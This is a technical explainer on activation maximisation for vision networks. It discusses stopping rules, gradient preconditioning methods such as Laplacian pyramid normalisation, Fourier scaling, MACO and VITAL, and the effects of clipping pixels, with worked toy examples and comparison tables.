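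Yet the start image was essential. For each feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski had the network generate a picture while they artificially strengthened that feature, and used it as the start image. Every feature they used for tuning ended in high-frequency noise without this image, but one gave recognisable human figures when they used it. The strengthened pictures for that feature were mostly a uniform grey-blue, so the figures probably didn't come directly from the start image. But at one of the three stages of image generation they examined for that feature, the result was a plain image that resembled the start image, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at another stage.

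### When should the run stop?

Most recipes stop after a fixed number of steps. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) shows why that number is difficult to choose. It prints the images of four channels at successive step counts and warns against optimising for too long. It also reports that deeper layers generally need more steps to reach a similar level of development. If we compare two layers after the same number of steps, the deeper one may look vague only because its run was too short.

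Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps for every visualisation, across four networks and many layers. They found that the vision transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse than those of the older types of network, and attributed this to how transformers process images. But they also note that optimisation gets harder as models grow, and the vision transformer was the largest of the four, so some of the vagueness could be because 1,000 steps were too few for its optimisation to finish.

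To prevent ugly artefacts, Keras' *Deep Dream* stops early at an image size and moves on to the next if the objective exceeds 15. In the published run, the objective never got that high. It rose to 5.69 at the first size, fell to 1.11 when the program enlarged the image, rose to 8.30, fell to 1.27, and then reached 9.10. Because of these drops, the final objective doesn't measure everything that a run with several sizes has achieved.

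A fixed threshold also brings back the dependence on scale that normalisation removes. If we multiplied the objective by 1,000, the normalised steps would stay the same, but its value at the first step would be 450 instead of 0.45. The program would stop after one step at each image size and return a different picture. A threshold that suits one unit can easily be too high or too low for another.

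An alternative is to stop when the gradient becomes small. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) does this because the number of steps was one of two critical settings in earlier programs, both tuned mainly for GoogLeNet. The right number also depended on the other setting, the weight of a term that makes images of the same unit differ from each other. The rule has to use the gradient before normalisation, since the normalised gradient never gets smaller. It wouldn't work for the four-pixel unit, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

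Another option is to stop when the objective levels off, but the image may still be changing at that point. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, visualised class outputs of InceptionV3 and found that the objective reached a plateau by 2,000 steps. Using five times as many steps on an image 3.5 times as large then produced colourful, detailed objects on a grey background. Because both settings changed at once, we can't tell whether the longer run revealed more or the larger image only had space for more objects.

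### Olah's 2,560 steps and the Adam optimiser

Olah and colleagues ran most of the optimisations in *Feature Visualization* for 2,560 steps, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05. For each value it adjusts, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. At every step, it changes the value by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. A value with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is, while a value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less.

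Multiplying 0.05 by 2,560 gives 128, which doesn't belong in the recipe table because Olah and colleagues described the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and adjusted the strength of each pattern rather than the pixel values. A change of 128 in one of these strengths doesn't correspond to a fixed share of the pixel range. Adam also divides each value by a different number, so it changes the direction of the step as well as its length, unlike the divisors in the recipe table. The program shifted, scaled and rotated the image at random before each step.

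For these reasons, we can't attribute the quality of these well-known images to the number of steps. Olah and colleagues say that the many settings make fair comparisons hard, although the images seemed to get better and develop faster when they adjusted wave patterns instead of pixels.

They also remark that plain gradient descent "seems to continue improving" as the number of steps increases exponentially, but they give no measurement. If their impression is right, going from 100 to 200 steps would do about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and there would be no natural stopping point. At all of these points the run is still moving, though very slowly, and has not reached a maximum.

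More steps don't remove the noise either. Olah and colleagues still got noise when they carefully tuned only the learning rate. They add that some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear if the run is long enough, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

### What do papers from 2025 and 2026 use?

Recent papers mostly combine a fixed number of steps with other measures against noise. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and runs for a fixed number of steps, randomly transforming the image and penalising large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues to visualise concepts such as "pool table" and "horse". Zhu and Cangelosi use the 1,000 steps described above and, like Olah and colleagues, adjust wave patterns instead of pixels. They say the method requires a learning rate and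 a stopping criterion, but they don't give the learning rate for their visualisations, so we can't calculate how far their images could move.

None of these papers measures the effect on the finished image of changing only the step size or only the number of steps. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the usual recipes don't seem to be based on one.

*FAME* (2026) varies step size and number of steps separately, but for heatmaps that mark which parts of a photograph influenced the network. After one iteration, the heatmaps were very coarse. They settled between roughly 75 and 200 iterations, and beyond 300 the main change was more activity in the background. Smaller steps gave smoother but weaker heatmaps, and moderately larger steps gave more contrast. These numbers may not apply to images that a program builds up from noise.

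Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned their program's settings one group at a time, using the first 30 channels of one layer and the first 30 features they extracted from it. For both, they chose Adam with 100 steps and a step size of 0.05. They judged the images by eye because there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is, so the chosen settings are the ones that gave the images they preferred. Other settings might suit units in other layers, which they did not use for tuning.

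## Why can rescaling the gradient change which patterns appear?

Dividing the whole gradient by one number changes how far the image moves but not the direction. If a program divides different parts of the gradient by different numbers, the direction changes too, and a pattern that was too weak to see can dominate the image. Optimisation researchers call this preconditioning. In activation maximisation, people use it mainly to suppress high-frequency patterns, such as fine noise or a checkerboard, which change from one pixel to the next.

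Suppose the gradient along a long row of grey pixels is 11, -9, 11, -9 and so on. It is the sum of a coarse part, which is 1 at every pixel, and a fine part, which alternates between 10 and -10. The coarse part would brighten the whole row, and the fine part would turn it into stripes. Dividing the whole gradient by a single number leaves the fine part ten times as strong as the coarse part, so mostly stripes appear. Dividing each part by its own strength makes them equally strong, and the step becomes 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on.

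### Where does the fine detail come from?

These strengths are invented, but real gradients also contain a lot of fine detail. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, but they think an important part of the cause is strided convolution and pooling, which shrink the image inside the network. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, and the stride is the number of pixels the filter moves each time.

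*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a filter's stride produces a grid in the gradient. The image is 16 by 16 pixels, all with the value 1. The filter is 2 by 2 with the weights 1, 1, 1 and -1, it moves with a stride of 2, and the activation is the sum of its outputs. The filter covers each pixel once, so each pixel's gradient is the weight applied to it. In every 2 by 2 block, three pixels have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has -1, which makes a regular grid. With a stride of 1, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border, so those pixels would all have a gradient of 2 and there would be no grid among them.

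A one-pixel filter with a stride of 2 skips three-quarters of the pixels, and those pixels get no gradient through that filter. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet50 and ResNet34 contain such filters.

Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest number in each small block, so the backward pass sends the block's whole gradient to one position. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the fine detail in gradients layer by layer and found a jump at each max-pooling step in ResNet50 and VGG16. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the jump considerably.

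They found much the same pattern in untrained networks, whose weights are random. These networks haven't learned anything, so a checkerboard in their gradients can't be a learned feature. So if an image from a trained network contains a checkerboard, we should suspect the architecture before concluding that the unit responds to checkerboards.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested how well the gradient predicts the network's output after a small change to the image. Removing the high frequencies from the gradient made these predictions only slightly worse. This suggests that the coarse part contains most of the gradient's information about the network's behaviour, at least for the changes they tested. But activation maximisation changes the image along the gradient itself, and there the fine part can matter a lot. In the row of pixels, the fine part adds the stripes, which account for 100/101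 of the rise in activation from a plain gradient step.

### How does Laplacian pyramid normalisation work?

Mordvintsev noticed in his 2016 notebook that his images contained mostly high frequencies, even when he worked at several image sizes. He considered blurring the image a little at every step so that coarse patterns could catch up, but this would have required more steps. Instead, he strengthened the low frequencies in the gradient with a method he called Laplacian Pyramid Gradient Normalization. The code in izgzhen's copy does this at every step:

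1. Blur the gradient and keep every second pixel in each direction. This gives a coarse version, half as wide and half as high.
2. Enlarge the coarse version to the original size and subtract it from the gradient. What remains is the finest band.
3. Do the same to the coarse version, until there have been four splits. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives bands 224, 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide, plus a very coarse remainder 14 pixels wide.
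4. Divide each of the five bands by its own RMS.
5. Enlarge the coarsest band, add the next one, enlarge the sum, and continue until the result has the original size.
6. Multiply this result by the step size and add it to the image.

After the division, each band has an RMS of 1, however strong or weak it was before. The only exception is a band that is practically zero, because the code doesn't let the divisor fall below 1e-10.

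The combined step can also be longer than one normalised by a single number. If the five bands were unrelated and kept their strength when enlarged, their sum would have an RMS of about 2.2, the square root of 5. The same step size of 1.0 can therefore produce a larger step in the notebook's pyramid version than in its simple version. Mordvintsev reported "a nice smooth image" after only 10 steps at each of three image sizes.

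Other programs use fixed factors. Szokalski and Modrzejewski split the gradient into wave patterns and divide each one by its frequency, so a wave that repeats 16 times across the image gets a sixteenth of the weight of a wave that repeats once. In their tuning, this improved the result or made no difference in nearly every comparison. Blurring the gradient was less reliable. A mild blur that faded during the run improved the images of the network's own channels but harmed those of the features they had extracted from the layer.

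Rescaling the gradient only slows the build-up of fine detail, while blurring the image removes detail, including real edges. As Olah and colleagues point out, fine detail can still build up after rescaling if the gradient keeps adding to it.

### Steepest ascent under different measures of distance

The gradient is the direction in which the activation rises fastest when we measure a step by its L2 length. With other measures of length, different directions are steepest.

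The L-infinity length of a step is the largest change it makes to any single pixel. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, there is no reason to change some pixels by less, because that doesn't reduce the step's length. The steepest step therefore depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, and moves every pixel by exactly 0.1, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

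For the four-pixel unit from earlier, with the gradient (3, 1, -0.1, 0.1), a sign step is (0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1) and raises the activation by 0.42. A plain gradient step whose largest change is also 0.1 raises it by only 0.334. The sign step is steeper when steps are measured by their largest pixel change, but it makes all four pixels look equally important in the resulting picture.

Adam's first step is also a sign step, apart from a tiny constant in its divisor. Both of its running averages are based on only one gradient, so each value moves by the full learning rate. When Adam is run directly on pixel values, it may therefore cause some of the noise in the image.

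Olah and colleagues used a third measure, based on what photographs look like. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so when the photograph is described as a sum of wave patterns (its Fourier basis), the coarse waves are strong and the fine ones weak. They scaled the waves so that all of them have the same typical strength in photographs. In these units, the same change counts as a much shorter step when it is made to a coarse wave than to a fine one. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training pictures and removed them. They call the resulting space decorrelated.

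Suppose a wave has the scale factor w, so that changing its setting by 1 changes the wave in the image by w. The activation is then w times as sensitive to the setting, so the gradient is w times as large. Converting the setting back into pixels multiplies the resulting change by w again. Plain gradient ascent therefore multiplies each wave in the step by w².

This table shows the calculated steps for the row of pixels, all scaled to an RMS of 1. The last row uses invented scale factors of 10 for the coarse part and 1 for the fine part.

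| Type of step | Odd pixels | Even pixels | Coarse part | Fine part | Rise in activation per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (L2) | 1.09 | -0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.05 |
| Sign (L-infinity) | 1.00 | -1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Each band divided by its own RMS | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.78 |
| Scaled waves | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.99 |

The sign step turns 11 and -9 into 1 and -1, which removes the coarse part completely. Olah and colleagues saw the same tendency in a real network, where the L-infinity direction had more high frequencies than the plain gradient and the decorrelated direction had fewer.

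The scaled waves brighten the even pixels, although the gradient there is -9 and darkening them would raise the activation. The step as a whole produces a smoother row than a plain gradient step of the same length, but raises the activation only a fifth as much.

Without the scale factors, the Fourier basis makes no difference to plain gradient ascent, because w is then 1 for every wave. Zhu and Cangelosi's formula for their Fourier method has no such factors. They say the method suppresses high-frequency noise, but any such effect would have to come from something else, such as an optimiser that adjusts each wave separately.

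Adam is such an optimiser, and Olah and colleagues combined it with the scaled waves. On the first step, Adam changes every setting by the same amount, so each wave in the image changes in proportion to its w. The sizes of these changes therefore come entirely from photographs, and the unit determines only their signs. Later steps depend more on the unit, because Adam moves a setting further when its gradient is steady.

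### Does preconditioning only speed up the search?

A unit can have many maxima, and preconditioning can change which one the image reaches by changing the direction of the early steps. It can't move a smooth maximum or create a new one, because the whole gradient is zero at a smooth maximum and multiplying its parts by positive numbers leaves it at zero. If the image would reach the same maximum either way, preconditioning may only get it there faster.

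A made-up unit shows how this can happen. Let u be the strength of a fine pattern and v the strength of a coarse one, and let the activation be

f = u² + v²/2 - u⁴/4 - v⁴/4 - 1.5u²v²

Each pattern raises the activation at first, but the last term makes them compete. One maximum has only the fine pattern (u = 1.41, v = 0) and an activation of 1. Another has only the coarse pattern (u = 0, v = 1) and an activation of 0.25. If we start with u and v both at 0.1 and take small gradient steps, the fine pattern grows faster and we reach the first maximum. If we multiply the coarse part of every gradient by 10, we reach the second. That image is smoother and has a quarter of the activation, although the formula and the starting point are the same.

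It is harder to tell whether this happens in real networks, and Olah and colleagues left the question open. They found that plain gradient descent seemed to keep improving with many more steps, so preconditioning may only reach the same result faster. They also found that preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other measure against noise switched off, so it may lead to a different result. Neither observation is conclusive, because a slow run that is still improving could be heading for a different maximum, and an image with less noise could simply be closer to the same one.

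Which maximum a run would eventually reach may not matter much to someone looking at the finished picture. Most runs stop long before they reach one, so a pattern that grows ten times as fast as the others will dominate the image.

### MACO fixes the strength of every wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that the scaled Fourier basis stops working well on larger networks. They used it to maximise all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer, and the images had far more high-frequency content than photographs. They didn't see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

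This complicates the explanation based on pooling. Unlike VGG, the vision transformer doesn't use max-pooling, and Muzellec and colleagues found that its gradients were smoother. Pooling and strides put fine patterns into gradients, but they can't be the only reason for fine patterns in finished images.

Fel and colleagues' solution is magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is how far it is shifted sideways. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs. Gradient ascent adjusts only the phases, so there are half as many numbers to optimise. They chose to optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly from them.

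Preconditioning slows some changes to the image, while MACO prevents any change to its Fourier magnitudes. Changing the magnitudes of MACO's final image could therefore still increase the unit's activation.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and on ResNetV2. They made 500 images with each method, one per class. MACO ran for 256 steps with random crops and added noise, and the Fourier method used ten kinds of random transformation.

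| Measure | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Distance from photographs of the class, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| FID, MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Recognised by six other networks, MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| Recognised by six other networks, Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

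Lower scores are better on the first two measures. MACO has a small advantage on FID, which compares a set of images with a set of photographs, and a much larger advantage on recognition by other networks.

They also showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a class output more. Some participants also saw MACO images, some saw images made with the Fourier method, and some had no such help. The odds of a correct choice were 2.0 to 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no help (calculated from the published coefficients). The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no help. This is good evidence that MACO images can help people predict a network's response, but only for class outputs, where a recognisable object is a useful hint.

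More realistic images produced lower activations. On FlexiViT, the full method reached an average class score of 5.1. Removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of photographs. For example, if a unit responds to a fine, regular grid, MACO can shift the waves that make up the grid but can't make them stronger than they are in an average photograph.

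### What has replaced or improved on MACO?

For a class output, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to 50 photographs of the class. It then adjusts an image until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution, instead of maximising the activation. Real photographs rarely contain many copies of the same feature, such as an eye, so this discourages the repeated patterns that are common in activation maximisation.

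They also tested the older methods again. This table gives the share of images that the network under study assigned to the intended class.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.30% | 29.43% | 99.90% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.07% | 66.07% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.53% | 9.20% | 99.93% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.30% | 44.33% | 99.80% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.03% | 24.87% | 89.60% |

The MACO figure for ResNet50 is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, where six other networks recognised 82 to 97% of MACO's images for ResNetV2. ResNet50 didn't recognise most of the images MACO made for it, and with larger images, of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the figure fell to 2.10%. The two studies used different versions of the network, different image sizes and slightly different optimisers, and we can't tell which difference was responsible. But fixing the magnitudes evidently isn't enough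 to guarantee a good image.

Görgün and colleagues compared the synthetic images for units inside ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, the Fourier and MACO images activated the units less than the photographs did, and VITAL's images activated them slightly more. A method designed to maximise activation should do better, so these runs probably stopped far from a maximum or had too little freedom to reach one.

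VITAL's high scores call for some caution, though, because an image that produces the same responses as 50 photographs of mushrooms will look like a mushroom even if the class output uses only part of the image. When Görgün and colleagues gave more weight to responses that mattered for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and the colour of its spores. The image made without this weighting was more recognisable, but it included parts that the output relied on less.

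Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise Olah's method, MACO and VITAL alike for artefacts that come from their constraints. They propose drawing samples from a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, and favouring samples that activate the unit. The probability of an image x is proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

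where p(x) is how likely the image is as a natural picture, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 1, an image whose activation is higher by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the other. Zhou and colleagues report that this works on features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. But the smoothness and realism now come from the generator, and Fel and colleagues had avoided generators because it is impossible to separate a generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

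The older methods remain in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO and says that the fixed magnitudes keep the image within the distribution of natural images. That is an overstatement, because the same magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture that doesn't look like a photograph. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses Fourier preconditioning and adds a penalty on pixel values to encourage dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its images isn't evidence about the feature either.

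### Is a smooth picture evidence that the unit responds to smooth shapes?

If the program rescaled the gradient by frequency, a prominent coarse pattern in the picture isn't evidence that the unit responds strongly to that pattern. Suppose the coarse part of the gradient in the row of pixels were 0.01 instead of 1. Dividing each band by its own RMS would still give the step 2, 0, 2, 0, because it would strengthen the coarse part relative to the fine part a thousandfold instead of tenfold. The picture would look the same as before, although this unit hardly responds to overall brightness.

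Within each band, the division keeps the gradient's direction, so the unit still determines where the band gets brighter or darker. In MACO, the unit determines the phases, and with them the positions of edges and shapes. We can't read the unit's balance between coarse and fine detail from the image, because the pyramid resets that balance at every step and MACO fixes it in advance. The pyramid code computes the missing numbers, the RMS values of all five bands, so that it can divide by them, but it doesn't print them.

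## What does clipping pixels to the valid range do to the image?

Clipping limits how far gradient ascent can raise the image's contrast. But over a long run it also drives pixel values to the ends of the valid range, so a pixel that has little effect on the unit's activation can end up as black or white as one that has a large effect.

Without a limit, the activation of a linear unit can grow for ever, and so can that of a unit in a network of weighted sums and ReLUs without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums). If we double every pixel value, with mid-grey as zero, the first layer's sums double. The ReLUs pass on doubled outputs, so the next layer's sums double as well, and so on up to the unit. For any positive number k,

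f(kx) = k × f(x)

If an image has a positive activation, we can raise the activation as far as we like just by increasing the contrast. Bias terms rarely prevent this because they stay the same size while everything else grows, so they have little effect at very high contrast.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, note that networks with normalisation layers need a limit for a different reason. These layers divide responses by a measure of their own size, so rescaling the image doesn't change the output, and the objective doesn't determine the contrast. (Batch normalisation, which InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 use, doesn't have this effect, because after training it only scales and shifts responses by fixed constants.) Their earlier paper, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), adds that the first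 few layers depend somewhat on contrast, because training fits their biases to the pixel values of natural images.

### Clipping is a projection onto a box

Clipping every pixel value to the range from -1 to 1 replaces an image with the nearest valid image. The valid images form a box, which is a square for two pixel values, a cube for three, and the same shape in 150,528 dimensions for 150,528 values, so clipping is a projection onto this box. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel value, so we can minimise it one value at a time. Clipping does this by leaving each valid value as it is and moving each invalid one to the nearer end of the range.

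Dai and colleagues call their method projected gradient ascent because their program clips the image to the range 0 to 1 after every step. Their settings keep the image close to its starting point, so the gradient can have pushed few pixels to 0 or 1.

For a linear unit, such as the four-pixel one, the formula gives the best image in the box directly. Each pixel contributes its weight times its value, regardless of the other pixels, so a pixel with a positive weight should be as bright as possible and a pixel with a negative weight as dark as possible. At the maximum, every pixel with a non-zero weight is saturated, and the activation is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which for the four-pixel unit is 3 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 4.2.

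This image preserves the sign of each weight but not its size. We would most like to know the size because, in a linear model, it determines how important the weight's pixel is, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) note in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

In a colour image, the red, green and blue channels saturate separately, so a fully saturated picture can contain only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. Nguyen and colleagues list unnatural colours as a common fault of images made without any constraint to look natural, and saturation is one possible cause.

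### The four-pixel unit from grey to full saturation

The next table shows activation maximisation for the unit f = 3a + b - 0.1c + 0.1d, starting from a grey image. The program divides the gradient by its standard deviation, uses a step size of 0.1 and clips to the range -1 to 1 after every step. All the values are calculated.

| Steps | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Fourth pixel | Activation |
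|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.33 | -0.03 | 0.03 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 | -0.04 | 0.04 | 3.42 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | -0.11 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | -0.41 | 0.41 | 4.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | -0.82 | 0.82 | 4.16 |
| 123 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 4.20 |

After four steps, each pixel's distance from grey is still proportional to its weight, so the image represents the unit accurately. The first pixel reaches white at step 5 and clipping keeps it there, while the others continue to change. By step 123, the third pixel is black and the fourth is white. Both are now as far from grey as the first pixel, but together they contribute only 0.2 of the total activation of 4.2.

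The last 110 steps raise the activation by about 4%, while the two weak pixels go from barely visible to full contrast. Long clipped runs therefore hide the difference between strong and weak preferences. The order in which the pixels saturate, at steps 5, 13 and 123, still shows this difference, so saving some of the intermediate images helps.

Clipping also changes the effect of normalisation. The first two pixels can't move any further, but their large gradient entries still count towards the standard deviation. From step 14 on, the RMS of the actual change is 0.006 per step, compared with 0.129 at the beginning. After step 123, the normalised steps no longer change the image, because each one pushes all four pixels out of the valid range and clipping puts them back.

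When the steps add up to less, the weak pixels stay faint. TensorFlow's 100 steps of 0.01 would leave them only 0.08 away from mid-grey. The 500 steps in its last version would leave them 0.41 away, ignoring changes in image size.

An optimiser that rescales each pixel separately saturates weak pixels much sooner. tf-keras-vis, a Python library for making such images, uses RMSprop by default, which divides each pixel's gradient by a running RMS of that pixel's gradients. At the default learning rate of 1.0, a pixel with a steady gradient moves at least one brightness level per step, however small its weight. It therefore gets from mid-grey to an end of the range in at most 128 steps, and a default run has 200. This calculation leaves out the library's penalties on large values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

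If the run starts from a photograph, some pixels are already at the minimum or maximum value. In an overexposed sky, for instance, pixels can get darker but not brighter. If the run added a pattern of bright and dark stripes there, clipping would remove the bright stripes, so the sky would come out darker on average even if the unit doesn't respond to overall brightness.

### Where do real networks differ from the linear case?

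A non-linear unit can have its maximum inside the box, like the earlier unit that responds most strongly to a particular light grey. ReLUs with bias terms are enough to produce such a peak:

f = 1 - ReLU(w - 0.35) - ReLU(0.35 - w)

With small steps from mid-grey, the pixel never gets near white, so the clip does nothing.

For a ReLU network without bias terms, we can prove less than for a linear unit. If the best image in the box has a positive activation, at least one of its pixel values must be saturated. Otherwise we could increase the contrast a little, stay inside the box and get a higher activation. As far as this argument shows, all the other values may lie anywhere in the range.

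The gradient of a real network changes during the run, so it can start pushing a pixel toward the opposite end of the valid range. For example, brightening a pixel may raise the unit's activation at first but lower it once the surrounding pixels have formed an edge.

Even so, saturation does seem to happen in practice. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried a hard limit on pixel intensity with no other penalty on large values, and found that "pixels tend to saturate". They didn't say how many, and their remark was about reconstruction, which means searching for an image that reproduces a given set of responses. Activation maximisation should push pixels harder towards the limit, because its objective rewards larger responses instead of responses of a particular size.

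A pixel that is still grey after a long clipped run can be informative. The unit's activation may be highest at that shade, the unit may not respond to that pixel, or the gradient may have been too small to saturate the pixel during the run. From a saturated pixel, we can infer only that the gradient pushed it in that direction for long enough.

### What do the alternatives look like?

Erhan and colleagues kept the norm of the whole image fixed instead of limiting each pixel, so making one pixel stronger requires making others weaker. They note that the image that most activates a first-layer unit is then proportional to the unit's filter, the pattern of its weights. It has a strong central pattern with faint surroundings, and it shows both the signs and the relative sizes of the weights.

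A fixed norm doesn't keep individual pixels within the valid range. If a unit responds to only 1% of the image, all the contrast ends up in that patch, making the typical pixel value there ten times as large as if the contrast were spread evenly. Erhan and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem, because they wanted a picture of a filter, not necessarily a valid input.

They did not explain why limiting pixels to the range 0 to 1 had made their digit images worse. Part of the reason may be that this range excludes negative values. Whether darkening a pixel raises the unit's activation a lot or only slightly, the pixel would end at zero, the same value as the empty background of a digit.

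Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the class score:

score(x) - λ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling the contrast at most doubles the score of a network without biases, but it quadruples the penalty, so the best contrast is finite. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, so pixels the network doesn't use come out in the average colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues describe images made this way as "slightly discernible" in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015).

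For a linear unit, this penalty makes each pixel equal to its weight divided by 2λ. The image therefore preserves the relative sizes of the weights, and its contrast reflects the unit's sensitivity. With the same λ, a unit that is a thousand times less sensitive gets an image with a thousandth of the contrast. Dividing the gradient of the whole objective by its standard deviation doesn't change the optimal image. But if the program normalises only the activation's gradient and then subtracts the penalty's, weak and strong units get the same contrast again.

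In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised the sixth power of the pixel values instead of the square. This penalty barely affects moderate values but rises steeply for large ones. Doubling a pixel's strength multiplies its penalty by 64. In 2015 they applied the penalty to the three colours of a pixel together, because treating them separately might slightly bias the colours. They also added a hard limit at twice the typical strength, and projected the image back within this limit after every step.

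The sixth power keeps most pixels away from the limit, but it also evens out their contrast. For a linear unit, each pixel's distance from grey is proportional to the fifth root of its weight, so a weight 30 times as large gives only about twice the contrast. The higher the exponent, the closer the result comes to the fully saturated image.

Lucid, the software library for the method of Olah and colleagues, makes invalid pixels impossible. The optimiser can choose any numbers it likes, and the program converts them into pixel values with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

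p = 1 / (1 + e^(-t))

The number t can take any value, but the pixel value p always lies between 0 and 1. A PyTorch program also called *Feature Visualization* converts its colours the way Lucid does and then finally applies the sigmoid. Bright areas approach white gradually, so they keep some of the gradation that clipping would remove.

Pixel values can also be left unlimited during the run, as in tf-keras-vis when the input range is set to None. How the image looks then depends on how the program converts the values for display.

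This table compares the calculated images for the four-pixel unit. The penalties and the norm are just strong enough for the first pixel to end at 1. The sigmoid's output is stretched to the range -1 to 1. Its row shows the image when the first pixel reaches 0.98 in small, plain gradient steps.

| Limit | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Fourth pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
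| Clipping, 123 steps | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 4.20 |
| Sixth-power penalty | 1 | 0.80 | -0.51 | 0.51 | 3.90 |
| Fixed norm or squared penalty | 1 | 0.33 | -0.03 | 0.03 | 3.34 |
| Sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.93 | -0.40 | 0.40 | 3.95 |
| No limit, 100 steps | 24.5 | 8.2 | -0.8 | 0.8 | 81.7 |

Among images within the valid range, those with higher activations show the unit's preferences less accurately, because once the first pixel reaches its limit, only strengthening the other pixels can raise the activation further.

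The sigmoid slows the strong pixels as they approach white, which gives the weak ones time to catch up, but it doesn't solve the problem of weak pixels. A 12-step clipped run with about the same activation leaves the third and fourth pixels only 0.10 from grey, a quarter of their contrast under the sigmoid. In Lucid, the effect is harder to predict because the optimiser adjusts the strengths of waves that cover the whole image.

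### Can a saturated pixel come back?

Clipping lets a saturated pixel move away from the limit as soon as its gradient reverses. Anything beyond the end of the range is discarded, so the pixel stays at exactly 1 however long the gradient pushes it outwards. If its normalised gradient then changes to -1, a step size of 0.1 takes it to 0.9 after one step and to mid-grey after ten. Without clipping, the first pixel in the table would be at 24.5 after 100 steps. If its gradient were then reversed, it would need another 96 steps to get back into the valid range.

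This works because the program computes the gradient first and clips the image afterwards, as TensorFlow's program does. If the clip were part of the formula that the program differentiates, a pixel outside the range would have a gradient of zero and stay outside it.

Momentum can delay a clipped pixel's return from the limit of the valid range. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2015 program adds each new gradient step to 0.9 times the previous movement. After many steps with the same gradient, the accumulated movement is about ten times a single step. If the gradient then reverses at the same strength, the pixel stays at the limit for six more steps and moves back on the seventh, ignoring the program's adaptive learning rate.

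With a sigmoid, a pixel near either limit moves back slowly because the curve is nearly flat there. Its slope is p × (1 - p), which is 0.25 at mid-grey but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The slope affects plain gradient ascent twice, once in computing the gradient for the sigmoid's input, t, and again in converting the change in t into a change in the pixel. For the same image gradient, a pixel at 0.99 therefore moves about 640 times more slowly than a mid-grey one.

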